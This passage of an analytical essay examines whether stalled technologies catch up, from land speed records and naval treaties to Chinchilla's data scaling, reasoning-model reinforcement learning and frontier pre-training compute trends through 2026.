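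Commercial products also tend to improve in bursts. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, followed 25 technologies, including lamps, printers and car batteries, and recorded the best product on sale each year. Their model of flat periods followed by sudden steps generally predicted the last five years of data better than smooth growth curves did.

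Across the 25 technologies, those with longer flat periods tended to improve in smaller steps (a correlation of −0.32), the opposite of what we would expect if capacity built up during those periods. Incandescent lamps went almost 20 years on average before an improvement of about 12%, while optical fibre improved roughly ninefold after less than two years. But after Sood and colleagues adjusted for factors such as a technology's age and its number of competitors, longer average flat periods were associated with somewhat larger steps. They had no data on research spending, so they couldn't tell whether engineers had neglected a technology during a flat period or had worked on it without success.

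At least one technology in this line of research recovered after a long stall. *Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) describes how gas-discharge lamps, which produce light by passing a current through a gas, stopped improving and fell behind arc lamps. After almost 20 years, a substantial improvement put them back in the lead.

### Heninger's search

In December 2023 Heninger looked for cases of catch-up growth, to see whether there was any historical precedent for the fear that AI would leap forward after a pause. He used several hundred graphs from AI Impacts' 21 case studies and the Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly track a technology's average cost and the quantity produced.

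He looked for clear upward trends that stopped, then rose rapidly back to their old line. When he found something similar, he investigated the cause. He counted a case as an overhang only if something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, caused the pause and better inputs drove the growth that followed. He also tried to think of technologies that a government had banned and later fully legalised.

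Heninger concluded that there were no good examples of a stalled metric jumping back. Many series had no clear trend, and many others grew at a similar or slower rate after a pause. He found only one series, the land speed record, in which growth sped up after an outside interruption.

### Jet cars

The land speed record, which the war had interrupted, shows how fast a metric can move once a new input such as the jet engine becomes available. In 1963 Craig Breedlove averaged more than 407 mph in a jet car and broke a record that had stood for 16 years, according to Michigan Public (2024). Half-brothers Walt and Art Arfons built rival jet cars that reached 413 and 434 mph. On 15 November 1965 Breedlove raised the record to 600.601 mph. His car cost $250,000 and used a surplus Navy jet engine, according to History.com's *Craig Breedlove sets new land-speed record* (2009), and the armed forces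 had already paid to develop that engine.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* calculates that growth in the record went from 1.8 mph a year just before the second jet car to 164 mph a year just after it. But no single new record jumped ten or more years ahead of a straight-line trend through the whole history, because the drivers raised the record in smaller steps. Measured against shorter trends, two of the early jet cars were 12 and 13 years ahead.

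By a rough calculation, jet cars briefly regained more than half of the ground the land speed record had lost against its earlier trend. The record rose from about 134 mph in 1922 to 370 mph in 1939, or about 14 mph a year. At that pace it would have passed 700 mph by 1963, some 300 mph above the actual record. Jet cars cut the gap to about 130 mph by the end of 1965, but progress stopped again in 1970. A British jet car reached 763 mph in 1997, but the old trend would have reached nearly 1,180 mph by then, so the gap was wider than before jet cars arrived.

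Without the jet engine, there would probably have been little catch-up. The fastest piston-engined car reached 449 mph in 2018, only 55 mph more than the 1947 record.

The sport's rules were another obstacle, which Heninger doesn't mention. The international motoring federation only recognised records by cars with at least four wheels and an engine that drove them. Breedlove's first jet car had three wheels and got its thrust from the exhaust. The federation didn't agree to accept such vehicles until December 1964. The rules may have discouraged some builders, but Breedlove went ahead without the federation's approval, so they probably explain only a small part of the delay. Heninger suggests that someone would have built a jet car earlier if the record had mattered more, and that growth would then have been smoother. If he is right, the jump was abrupt partly because few people had been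 trying.

AI Impacts' list includes a stall in the human altitude record that looks similar. Two balloonists reached 22 kilometres in 1935, and nobody went higher until a rocket plane did so by a small margin in 1951. In 1961 Yuri Gagarin reached about 327 kilometres, while the trend from 1920 to 1935 would have predicted only about 43. As with the jet car, the crucial engine came largely from military work. But the stall began four years before the war, so its cause is less clear. Governments also went on to spend far more on human spaceflight than anyone had spent on balloons. Much of the jump came from this greater effort, so it isn't good evidence of how fast altitude would have risen if effort had only returned to its old level.

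### Stalls that ended with a new design

Optical fibre looks most like Heninger's pattern. It returned to its old trendline once engineers had three changes working together, but Heninger rejects it as a precedent because the delay came from the technology itself.

The old trendline was a chain of *S-curves*. Each generation of cable improved slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off as it neared its limits. The chain looks like one steady trend if each generation arrives on time, but a late one makes it look like a stall followed by a recovery, even if engineers have been working hard throughout. Engineers may still have some latent capacity during such a stall. For example, if two of the three changes were ready before the last, they already had much of what they needed, but they couldn't have released that capacity by making more of the existing cable.

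Progress in particle accelerators followed three S-curves between about 1930 and 2010. Physicists got less and less from each design until a new one allowed much higher energies. Progress slowed from 1935 to 1940 and from 1960 to 1980, but never quite stopped. The brightness of artificial light did stall, for 17 years from 1943. Lasers then increased it by a factor of about ten billion in 16 years, after which it stalled for another 19.

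In these cases, including laser brightness, the speed of the recovery depended on what the new design could do, not on how long the metric had stalled.

### The end of Prohibition

Heninger also looked for bans that governments had completely reversed. The United States banned the production and sale of alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933. Manufacturing improved a good deal in those years, and other countries kept making alcohol, so American producers should have had better methods available when the ban ended.

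The natural test would compare production costs before and after the ban, but Heninger couldn't find suitable figures. Consumption estimates show that Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which gives no sign of a sudden fall in cost. This is weak evidence, because the ban ended during the Great Depression, when many people had little money for drink. Some states also kept their own bans, so the reversal was incomplete.

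### Warships after the naval treaty

Readers of Heninger's article suggested a better precedent. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited their battleships and aircraft carriers but not their aircraft. Aircraft improved enormously before the treaty expired at the end of 1936. Designers replaced biplanes with monoplanes and used much stronger engines, and pilots learned to fly from ships. One reader argued that this accumulated progress made the American carriers of the Second World War far more powerful when the navy started building them in large numbers. By one set of figures, the navy's total tonnage rose almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945.

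Heninger found data on the tonnage of many navies from 1865 to 2011, which seemed to show catch-up growth for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. He consulted Bean, a naval history blogger, who convinced him that the data were unreliable. The data mixed warships with supply ships and active ships with those in reserve, and some values seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger could not find data for the period that were accurate to within a factor of two.

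Bean also disputed the reader's explanation, arguing that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war with Japan. Without either the treaty or the war, it would not have had more than thirty large carriers by 1945, so the wartime fleet can't have been a return to the trend that the treaty interrupted. Tonnage also mostly measures how much a country chooses to spend. A sixfold rise in five years is good evidence that a rich country can expand production very quickly in an emergency, but little evidence about stored technical progress.

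The reader still had a point about aircraft. The treaty did not restrict them, so they kept improving and made each new carrier more useful than an older one. A better test would measure each ship's fighting power, but nobody in the discussion had that data.

### How far to trust the "No"

Heninger's result is a reason not to assume that a stalled metric will recover quickly. It isn't enough to estimate a probability, though, because he doesn't report how many of the several hundred series had an outside interruption. One partial recovery would be a fairly high rate among five interrupted series but a very low one among a hundred.

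The choice of data also affects how many recoveries a search finds. AI Impacts chose its case studies because they seemed likely to contain jumps, which should have made recoveries easier to find. The Performance Curve Database probably contains few examples of neglect followed by renewed effort. It mostly tracks costs and production, and companies rarely stop trying to cut the cost of a product they still sell. When they abandon a product, there may be no more data to record.

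Heninger reasonably excludes stalls with internal causes from his definition, because he wanted a precedent for a government-imposed pause on AI. But those stalls matter here, since engineers can also neglect a metric by choice, as they did with car horsepower, and build up latent capacity without any ban. Some readers thought his own examples qualified as overhangs.

Clean tests of a ban are rare because governments seldom lift one completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called for a halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with strict guidelines. Regulators have since relaxed some of these, but the rules are still tighter than before the halt. The American ban on supersonic flight may end in a similar way, with a noise limit replacing the speed limit. Heninger also cites a study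 of closely fought state referendums in which the chance that a policy was still in force fell to about 40% over a few decades and then levelled off. Many policies do end, but often so late that other things have changed too, so it is hard to attribute any catch-up growth to the repeal.

A more serious objection, from one reader, is that AI may depend more on computing power than most technologies, which improve mainly through research on the technology itself. When that research stops, little potential for a later jump builds up, but computing power could keep getting cheaper during an AI pause. If so, most of Heninger's graphs are poor comparisons for AI, and the best comparisons are cases where an important input kept improving because other customers wanted it. The land speed record is such a case, and it did jump. One or two examples can't establish a rule, but they fit the objection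 better than a general expectation of no catch-up. The objection also assumes that the input keeps improving during the pause, which is less certain when the paused industry is its main customer.

### Jumps in metrics that few people pursued

AI Impacts' larger project looked for sudden jumps, whether or not a stall came first. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events across 38 trends that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. They include the first nuclear weapons, two transatlantic telegraph cables and a superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones.

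The gap between product features and measures of overall performance is especially wide when every jump is counted. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend for features and 0.3 for performance measures. Secondary features often get less attention, so this could mean that neglected metrics jump more. Grace lists as an open question whether discontinuities are less likely when more people work directly on a metric, and she had no data on effort to answer it.

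Some of Grace's cases suggest how neglect could lead to a jump. In the First World War, Germany built the Paris Gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away. Its shells rose about 25 miles, while the previous record known to Grace was about one mile. The gun was inaccurate, wore out its barrels quickly and fired only a small payload, but the Germans mainly wanted to frighten people. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time before anyone had a reason to build it. If so, engineers could already have fired shells much higher, but only by sacrificing accuracy, barrel life and payload.

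The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it to carry passengers to the Far East, but demand was always too low, and its owners lost money for years before they sold it to lay telegraph cable. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for forty years. A determined builder can push a neglected metric far beyond its trend, but if few customers want the result, the metric may stall for decades.

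Other jumps marked the start of faster growth. The growth rate changed sharply in fifteen of the 38 trends, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden jump is a reason to expect faster progress soon afterwards, though the *Great Eastern* is an exception.

About a third of the 38 trends had a large and clear discontinuity, but that rate is probably too high for technology in general because of how AI Impacts chose the trends. Nuño Sempere tried a less selective sample in *a prior for technological discontinuities*, using 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged that 12 had shown a big discontinuity and guessed that about four of those, or 8% of the sample, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. The figure is rough because he relied mostly on reading about each technology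 and judging for himself.

### Progress hidden behind a threshold

Sometimes a metric jumps even though nobody has neglected it. Until 1919, ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic, and liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. That year John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the ocean. It took about 16 hours, at roughly four times the average speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts counts this as 351 years of progress in the speed at which a military payload could cross the Atlantic.

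Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before one could cross the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could fly at about 30 mph, close to the average speed of the best liner in 1909, so if it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But early planes could fly only a few hundred feet, and the shortest crossing was about 1,600 miles. Alcock and Brown averaged about 122 mph in 1919, four times the Wrights' speed. That is growth of about 9% a year over 16 years, but none of it counted towards the Atlantic record until a plane had enough range.

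Until planes had enough range to cross the Atlantic, improvements in their speed did not affect the record for crossing it. Once a plane had the range, all the earlier gains in speed counted at once. Aircraft speed and range had both improved fairly steadily, but an analyst who looked only at Atlantic crossings would have seen slow progress and then an enormous jump.

The first intercontinental missile, which the Soviet Union tested successfully in 1957, is a more extreme case because its range depends on its speed. A missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown ball, so it can't cover a long distance slowly. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the lowest launch speed that will carry it a distance R is

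v = √(g × R)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For 1,600 miles, or about 2,575 kilometres, v comes to about 5 kilometres per second. The missile leaves the ground at 45 degrees, so its speed across the ocean is about 70% of that, or nearly 8,000 mph. The fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' series before the missile crossed at about 330 mph.

Any missile that crossed the Atlantic in 1957 therefore had to break the record by a huge margin, even if rockets had been improving gradually. Grace points out that people could have predicted the jump by tracking the speed of rockets, which was rising faster than that of planes, and working out when rockets would be fast enough to reach another continent.

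## AI inputs that were neglected and then scaled fast: training data and reasoning

AI developers have twice discovered that they were underusing an input and then increased it quickly. The first was training data. Between 2020 and 2021, the largest language models grew from 175 billion to 530 billion *parameters*, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, but developers trained them on hardly any more text. Text is measured in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The sizes in this table come from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022), which introduced the last model listed, Chinchilla.

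| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 | 168 | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Jurassic | 178 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | 270 | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 20 |

The laboratories still had more text to train on, but many were following a rule that Jared Kaplan and colleagues had published in 2020. Under this rule, a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

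### The Chinchilla experiment

Training a model takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who doubles the parameters must therefore halve the tokens. To find the best split, Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

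They estimated the best split in three ways. First they trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and noted which did best at each level of compute. Then they fixed nine levels of compute and varied the size of the model. At each level, some middle size did better than both the smaller and the larger models. Finally they fitted a formula to all the results:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

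L is the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. All three methods suggested increasing model size and training text in roughly equal proportion, so with ten times as much compute, each should be about three times larger.

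The published formula contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the results from a graph and found that the original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods implied about 20. The fitting software had stopped too early, as the DeepMind team later confirmed. The corrected formula also gives about 20:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

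The table applies it to the two DeepMind models.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Loss that no model can avoid | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Total | 2.000 | 1.974 |

Nearly three-quarters of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little text. To match Chinchilla with Gopher's 300 billion training tokens, DeepMind would have needed a model with about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly eight times Gopher's compute.

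Hoffmann and colleagues trace Kaplan's error partly to how his team scheduled its training runs. Training usually adjusts a model in large steps at first and smaller ones towards the end. Kaplan's team spread this schedule over the same number of tokens in every run, then judged shorter training by results from partway through, while the steps were still large. This made shorter training look worse than it was. Many of the team's models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

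### What the extra text was worth

DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. It beat Gopher in 51 subjects and did worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

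Some of these gains probably came from other changes, such as a better method of adjusting Chinchilla's parameters. DeepMind also had only two large runs to compare. But the improvement was broad, and DeepMind had predicted it from smaller experiments.

One way to convert Chinchilla's 7.6-point lead over Gopher on MMLU into time is to compare it with the progress forecasters had expected. They had expected the best score to rise from 57.1% in June 2022 to 63.4% in June 2023. At that pace, the lead equals about 14 months of progress.

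The other way is to measure how much compute better balance saves. By the corrected formula, a well-balanced model could have reached Gopher's loss with about half the compute. The saving grows with scale, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates it at 3.7 times for models of 2023. This estimate assumes that developers switched from Kaplan's rule to DeepMind's, which is unclear for many models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, savings of 2 to 3.7 times equal 8 to 15 months of ordinary progress, far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity.

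The main obstacle had been a mistaken estimate, so DeepMind could use this latent capacity in a single training run. It already had the chips, and Chinchilla was trained on the same collection of text as Gopher. Unlike a car maker that adds power, DeepMind didn't have to give up anything its users wanted, because a smaller model is also cheaper to run.

### Training sets since 2022

Training sets kept growing after this step, but more steadily. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the online summary *DeepSeek V4*. It trained V4-Pro, released in April 2026, on 33 trillion, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. V4-Pro's training set was about 24 times as large as Chinchilla's, which means growth of 2.2 times a year between the two models.

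This is close to what DeepMind's result would suggest. If model size and training text grow in equal proportion, each grows with the square root of compute. Total training compute was growing about fourfold a year in 2025, according to *How far can reasoning models scale?* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. At that rate, text should roughly double each year.

Many developers now train models on well over 20 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, that ratio minimizes loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects many users can save money by training a smaller model for longer. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, on about 32 trillion tokens, or 113 per parameter. The model uses only 13 billion of those parameters to process each token.

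The supply of text may eventually limit the growth of training sets. *Will we run out of data?* (2022) estimates the stock of usable public text at around 400 trillion tokens and projects that developers will have used all of it by about 2028. V4-Pro used about a twelfth of that stock. If training sets grow 2.2-fold a year, they would match the full stock in a little over three years, around the middle of 2029.

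### Reasoning before and after o1

The second underused input was compute for reasoning. Until September 2024, most language models answered with little or no intermediate reasoning, and developers used little compute for reinforcement learning. That month, OpenAI announced o1, which had learned through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, the company's earlier model.

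| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high school students | 9% | 74% |
| MATH, competition problems | 60% | 95% |
| GPQA Diamond, expert questions in the sciences | 51% | 77% |
| Codeforces programming contests, rank among human competitors | 11th percentile | 89th percentile |

The gains were uneven even within science. In physics, o1 scored 93%, up from 60%, but in biology the score rose only from 62% to 69%. GPT-4o already scored 88% on MMLU, which left room for a gain of only a few points. In blind comparisons, people preferred an early version of o1 for mathematics and programming but not for some language tasks.

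Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* converts such gains into compute. It uses earlier GPT models to estimate how scores rise with pre-training compute and, from that, how much more GPT-4o would have needed to match its reasoning successors. On three mathematics and science tests, it would have needed roughly ten times as much, though the reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute. At Ho and colleagues' rate, ordinary progress would take about 27 months to cut the compute needed tenfold. The tenfold estimate is very uncertain and applies only to tests on which reasoning helps a lot. On about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, including guessing where a photograph was taken, reasoning models did essentially no better.

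Some of the gain came from using more compute on each answer. Epoch AI attributes about half of the gain in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to training and half to longer reasoning, which made outputs 10 to 20 times longer. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that longer reasoning accounts for most of the gain in the first reasoning models.

Reasoning was only partly a case of latent capacity. The chips and the pre-trained models existed before 2024, but OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023, so it needed time to find a method that worked. After OpenAI showed that such a method existed, others caught up quickly. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek released R1, which had very similar benchmark scores.

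### How far a small input can grow

The first reasoning models used so little reinforcement learning that developers could multiply it while adding little to the total training budget. For example, if reinforcement learning takes up 1 unit of a budget of 100 and the other 99 units stay the same, increasing it tenfold raises the total to 109.

| Growth in reinforcement learning | Units for reinforcement learning | Total budget | Budget increase for the latest tenfold step |
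|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 100 | |
| 10 times | 10 | 109 | 1.1 times |
| 100 times | 100 | 199 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 1,099 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000 times | 10,000 | 10,099 | 9.2 times |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds 9% to the budget, and a hundredfold increase doubles it. Each further tenfold increase requires several times as much money and hardware. If the total budget can grow only fourfold a year, growth in reinforcement learning soon has to slow to about that rate.

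Epoch AI applied this reasoning in May 2025. OpenAI had said that it trained its reasoning model o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, almost certainly referring to compute for reinforcement learning. It released o3 four months after the full version of o1. If reinforcement learning compute keeps growing tenfold every four months while the rest of the compute budget grows fourfold a year, a hundredfold gap between them would close in about ten months. After that, reinforcement learning compute could grow only as fast as the total budget, so the next tenfold increase would take about 20 months.

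Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how much compute they first used to train models to reason. Epoch AI estimates that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ operations, worth about $1 million, or 20% of the compute for its pre-training. Other developers used far less, partly because they could train on reasoning that stronger models had already written out. The share was under 1% for one Nvidia model and under 0.01% for Microsoft's small Phi-4-reasoning. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that every company was still spending little on this stage and that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains.

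Epoch AI expected reinforcement learning to reach the scale of the largest training runs perhaps within a year. At least one company, xAI, was quicker. Its July 2025 presentation of Grok 4 included a chart that appeared to show about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ord wrote in October that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had probably not reached that point but were close. By his estimate, reinforcement learning had grown about a millionfold while total training costs had at most doubled.

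At least one company, the coding software maker Cursor, went further in 2026. It said that it had used more compute for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pre-train the underlying model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). But the share varies between developers. The summary *DeepSeek V4* puts the cost of post-training DeepSeek's V3.2 at more than 10% of the cost of pre-training, which gives no clear sign of growth since R1. For V4, DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to train more than ten specialised models and then trained a single model to imitate them, so it is harder to say which compute counts as reinforcement learning.

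Total compute budgets are still growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the computing power of new AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5 times a year. A lab that has already caught up on reinforcement learning can still increase the compute it uses for it at similar rates, but no longer tenfold every few months.

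### How much more reinforcement learning can buy

Ord argues that the early gains took little compute only because the starting point was so low. In the graphs OpenAI published when it announced o1, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the improvement from 100 times as much inference compute would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

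Each earlier GPT generation used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. Ord combines his result with other estimates and calculates that a similar improvement through reinforcement learning would take a million times as much training compute. Developers could manage this once, when they started from almost nothing. For Grok 4, a second millionfold increase would require five new data centres the size of the existing one for every chip it contains, and five years of the world's electricity. Ord expected perhaps one more inexpensive tenfold increase beyond GPT-5.

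In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replied that the evidence for these rates is thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of its graphs, and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one set of experiments, much smaller than OpenAI's, an improved method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as a common older method.

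Developers probably did have a lot to learn about using reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., October 2025) was the first large systematic study of the subject, and it used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. Until then, the field had no method for predicting the results of more reinforcement learning that was comparable to its methods for pre-training. Kaplan's rule had led laboratories to divide their pre-training compute badly for two years, so they may have made similar mistakes with reinforcement learning. If so, some latent capacity remained even after spending had caught up.

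Ord also stresses that inference compute costs money every time someone uses the model, whereas a company pays for training once. Epoch AI agrees but points out that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on a hard mathematics benchmark in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Even with GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell to about a third in eight months.

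### Did overall progress speed up?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the successive records set by reasoning models and by other models. Since September 2024, the record for reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models.

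On the day OpenAI announced o1, the reasoning trend was at 137.3 and the other trend was at about 132.6. The 4.7-point gap equals around nine months of progress at the older pace. Even this modest gap is uncertain, because single models often score several points above or below their trend. Within six months, GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, outscored the small first version of o1.

In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5, about 19 points above the level the older trend would have reached. The initial step accounts for about a quarter of that lead, and the faster growth that followed contributed more.

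If developers had merely been catching up on reinforcement learning, progress should have slowed once further increases became expensive. The index shows no slowdown up to June 2026. It rose by about 15 points a year both from the first version of o1 to GPT-5 and from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. No model had beaten the latest record by 1 September 2026, when the data end, but an earlier record stood for more than three months at the start of 2025 before growth resumed.

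One explanation is that the leading laboratories reached the limit later than xAI, so the slowdown has yet to appear. Another is that better training methods and faster growth in inference compute have made up for it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. AI systems may also be speeding up research. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled, according to Globaia. METR added that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

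The date of the acceleration is also in doubt. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, estimated that growth in the index rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year in April 2024, five months before o1. The analysis used scores from before 2023, which Epoch AI calls highly uncertain, so the exact month deserves little weight. But if progress had already sped up by then, reasoning models can't be the whole cause.

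Broad indices may exaggerate the change as well, because they depend on which tests researchers include. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several possible trends on four measures and found that progress had sped up on three: the general index, a mathematics index, and METR's estimate of how long a person would need for tasks that models can complete half the time. On these, reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. All three measures lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easiest to apply.

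The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It tests models on unusual machine-learning problems and gives them only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Developers have not concentrated their reinforcement learning on tasks like this, which may be why steady growth fits the results best. But only about a year of earlier data was available, so a moderate change in pace would have been hard to detect.

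## Pre-training scale after effort moved elsewhere

While developers expanded reinforcement learning, the models they applied it to got smaller. OpenAI's largest model had grown from 117 million parameters with GPT-1 to 175 billion with GPT-3, and to a reported 1.8 trillion with GPT-4 in March 2023 (Erdil, 2024, *Frontier language models have become much smaller*). If growth had continued at the pace between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the largest models would have had nearly 8 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. Erdil estimated that the leading models were instead about a tenth the size of GPT-4. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* reports Epoch AI's estimates of roughly 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o and 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

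A small model can use a lot of compute if its developer trains it on more text, so total training compute is a better measure of effort than model size. The compute used in the largest runs kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, while outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10²⁵. This is about fourfold growth per year, though up to half of Grok 4's total may have gone to reinforcement learning rather than pre-training.

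Training compute grew more slowly for the best models than for the largest runs. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Their compute therefore grew less than 1.6-fold a year. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate the leading models would have used more than 50 times as much as GPT-4.

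| Model | Size or training compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.8 trillion parameters, 2 × 10²⁵ operations | Unofficial reports and outside estimates |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 200 billion parameters | Estimate |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 400 billion parameters | Estimate |
| Grok 3 (February 2025) | Over 10²⁶ operations | Estimate |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | Ten times GPT-4's compute | Aim disclosed by OpenAI staff |
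| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ operations | Estimate |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Less compute than GPT-4.5 | Estimate |
| Claude Mythos and OpenAI's "Spud" (2026) | About 10²⁷ operations | Estimate |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10²⁶ operations | Disclosed by Anthropic |

Epoch AI's *Model counts* gives the figure for Grok 3. A comment on the LessWrong forum post *My picture of the present in AI* gives the figure for Mythos and Spud (the internal name of an OpenAI model from about March 2026).

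The last two rows are hard to reconcile. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. Most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations, and many took far less, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). This does not rule out one much larger model. But the LessWrong figure estimates what Anthropic's computers could do in three months, so it is better evidence of the company's capacity than of what it ran.

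### Why the leading models stayed small

GPT-5 is the clearest case of a developer turning away from pre-training scale. Another hundredfold increase in training compute, like those between earlier GPT generations, would have taken about 10²⁷ operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 six months earlier.

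Epoch AI's main explanation is that reinforcement learning offered better returns. In its illustration, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending $20 million and $2 million. If returns were the reason, developers chose the stall, as with the stall in car horsepower around 1980. Unused capacity would build up as long as chips and methods kept improving, and developers would return to pre-training once reinforcement learning stopped being cheap. Epoch AI predicted such a return in September 2025, saying that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

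Large models are also expensive to run. The technical notes *GPT 4.5* list the model's price as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times the price of GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning adds to the expense because a model has to produce many long answers during training. Despite high running costs, a laboratory can still train a large model, use it privately, and train a smaller one to imitate it. If running costs were the main obstacle, capacity would build up, and the laboratory could use some of it before releasing a bigger model to customers.

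A shortage of text would leave laboratories with less spare capacity than their number of chips suggests, because a larger run would have too little to learn from. A shortage of data centres would leave them with hardly any spare capacity. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, explained that the company could not find enough compute for GPT-4.5 in one cluster and had to connect several. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expected the next increase in scale to come with the one-gigawatt sites due in 2026. If laboratories were only waiting for data centres, they were not neglecting pre-training scale, and their runs should have grown as each site opened.

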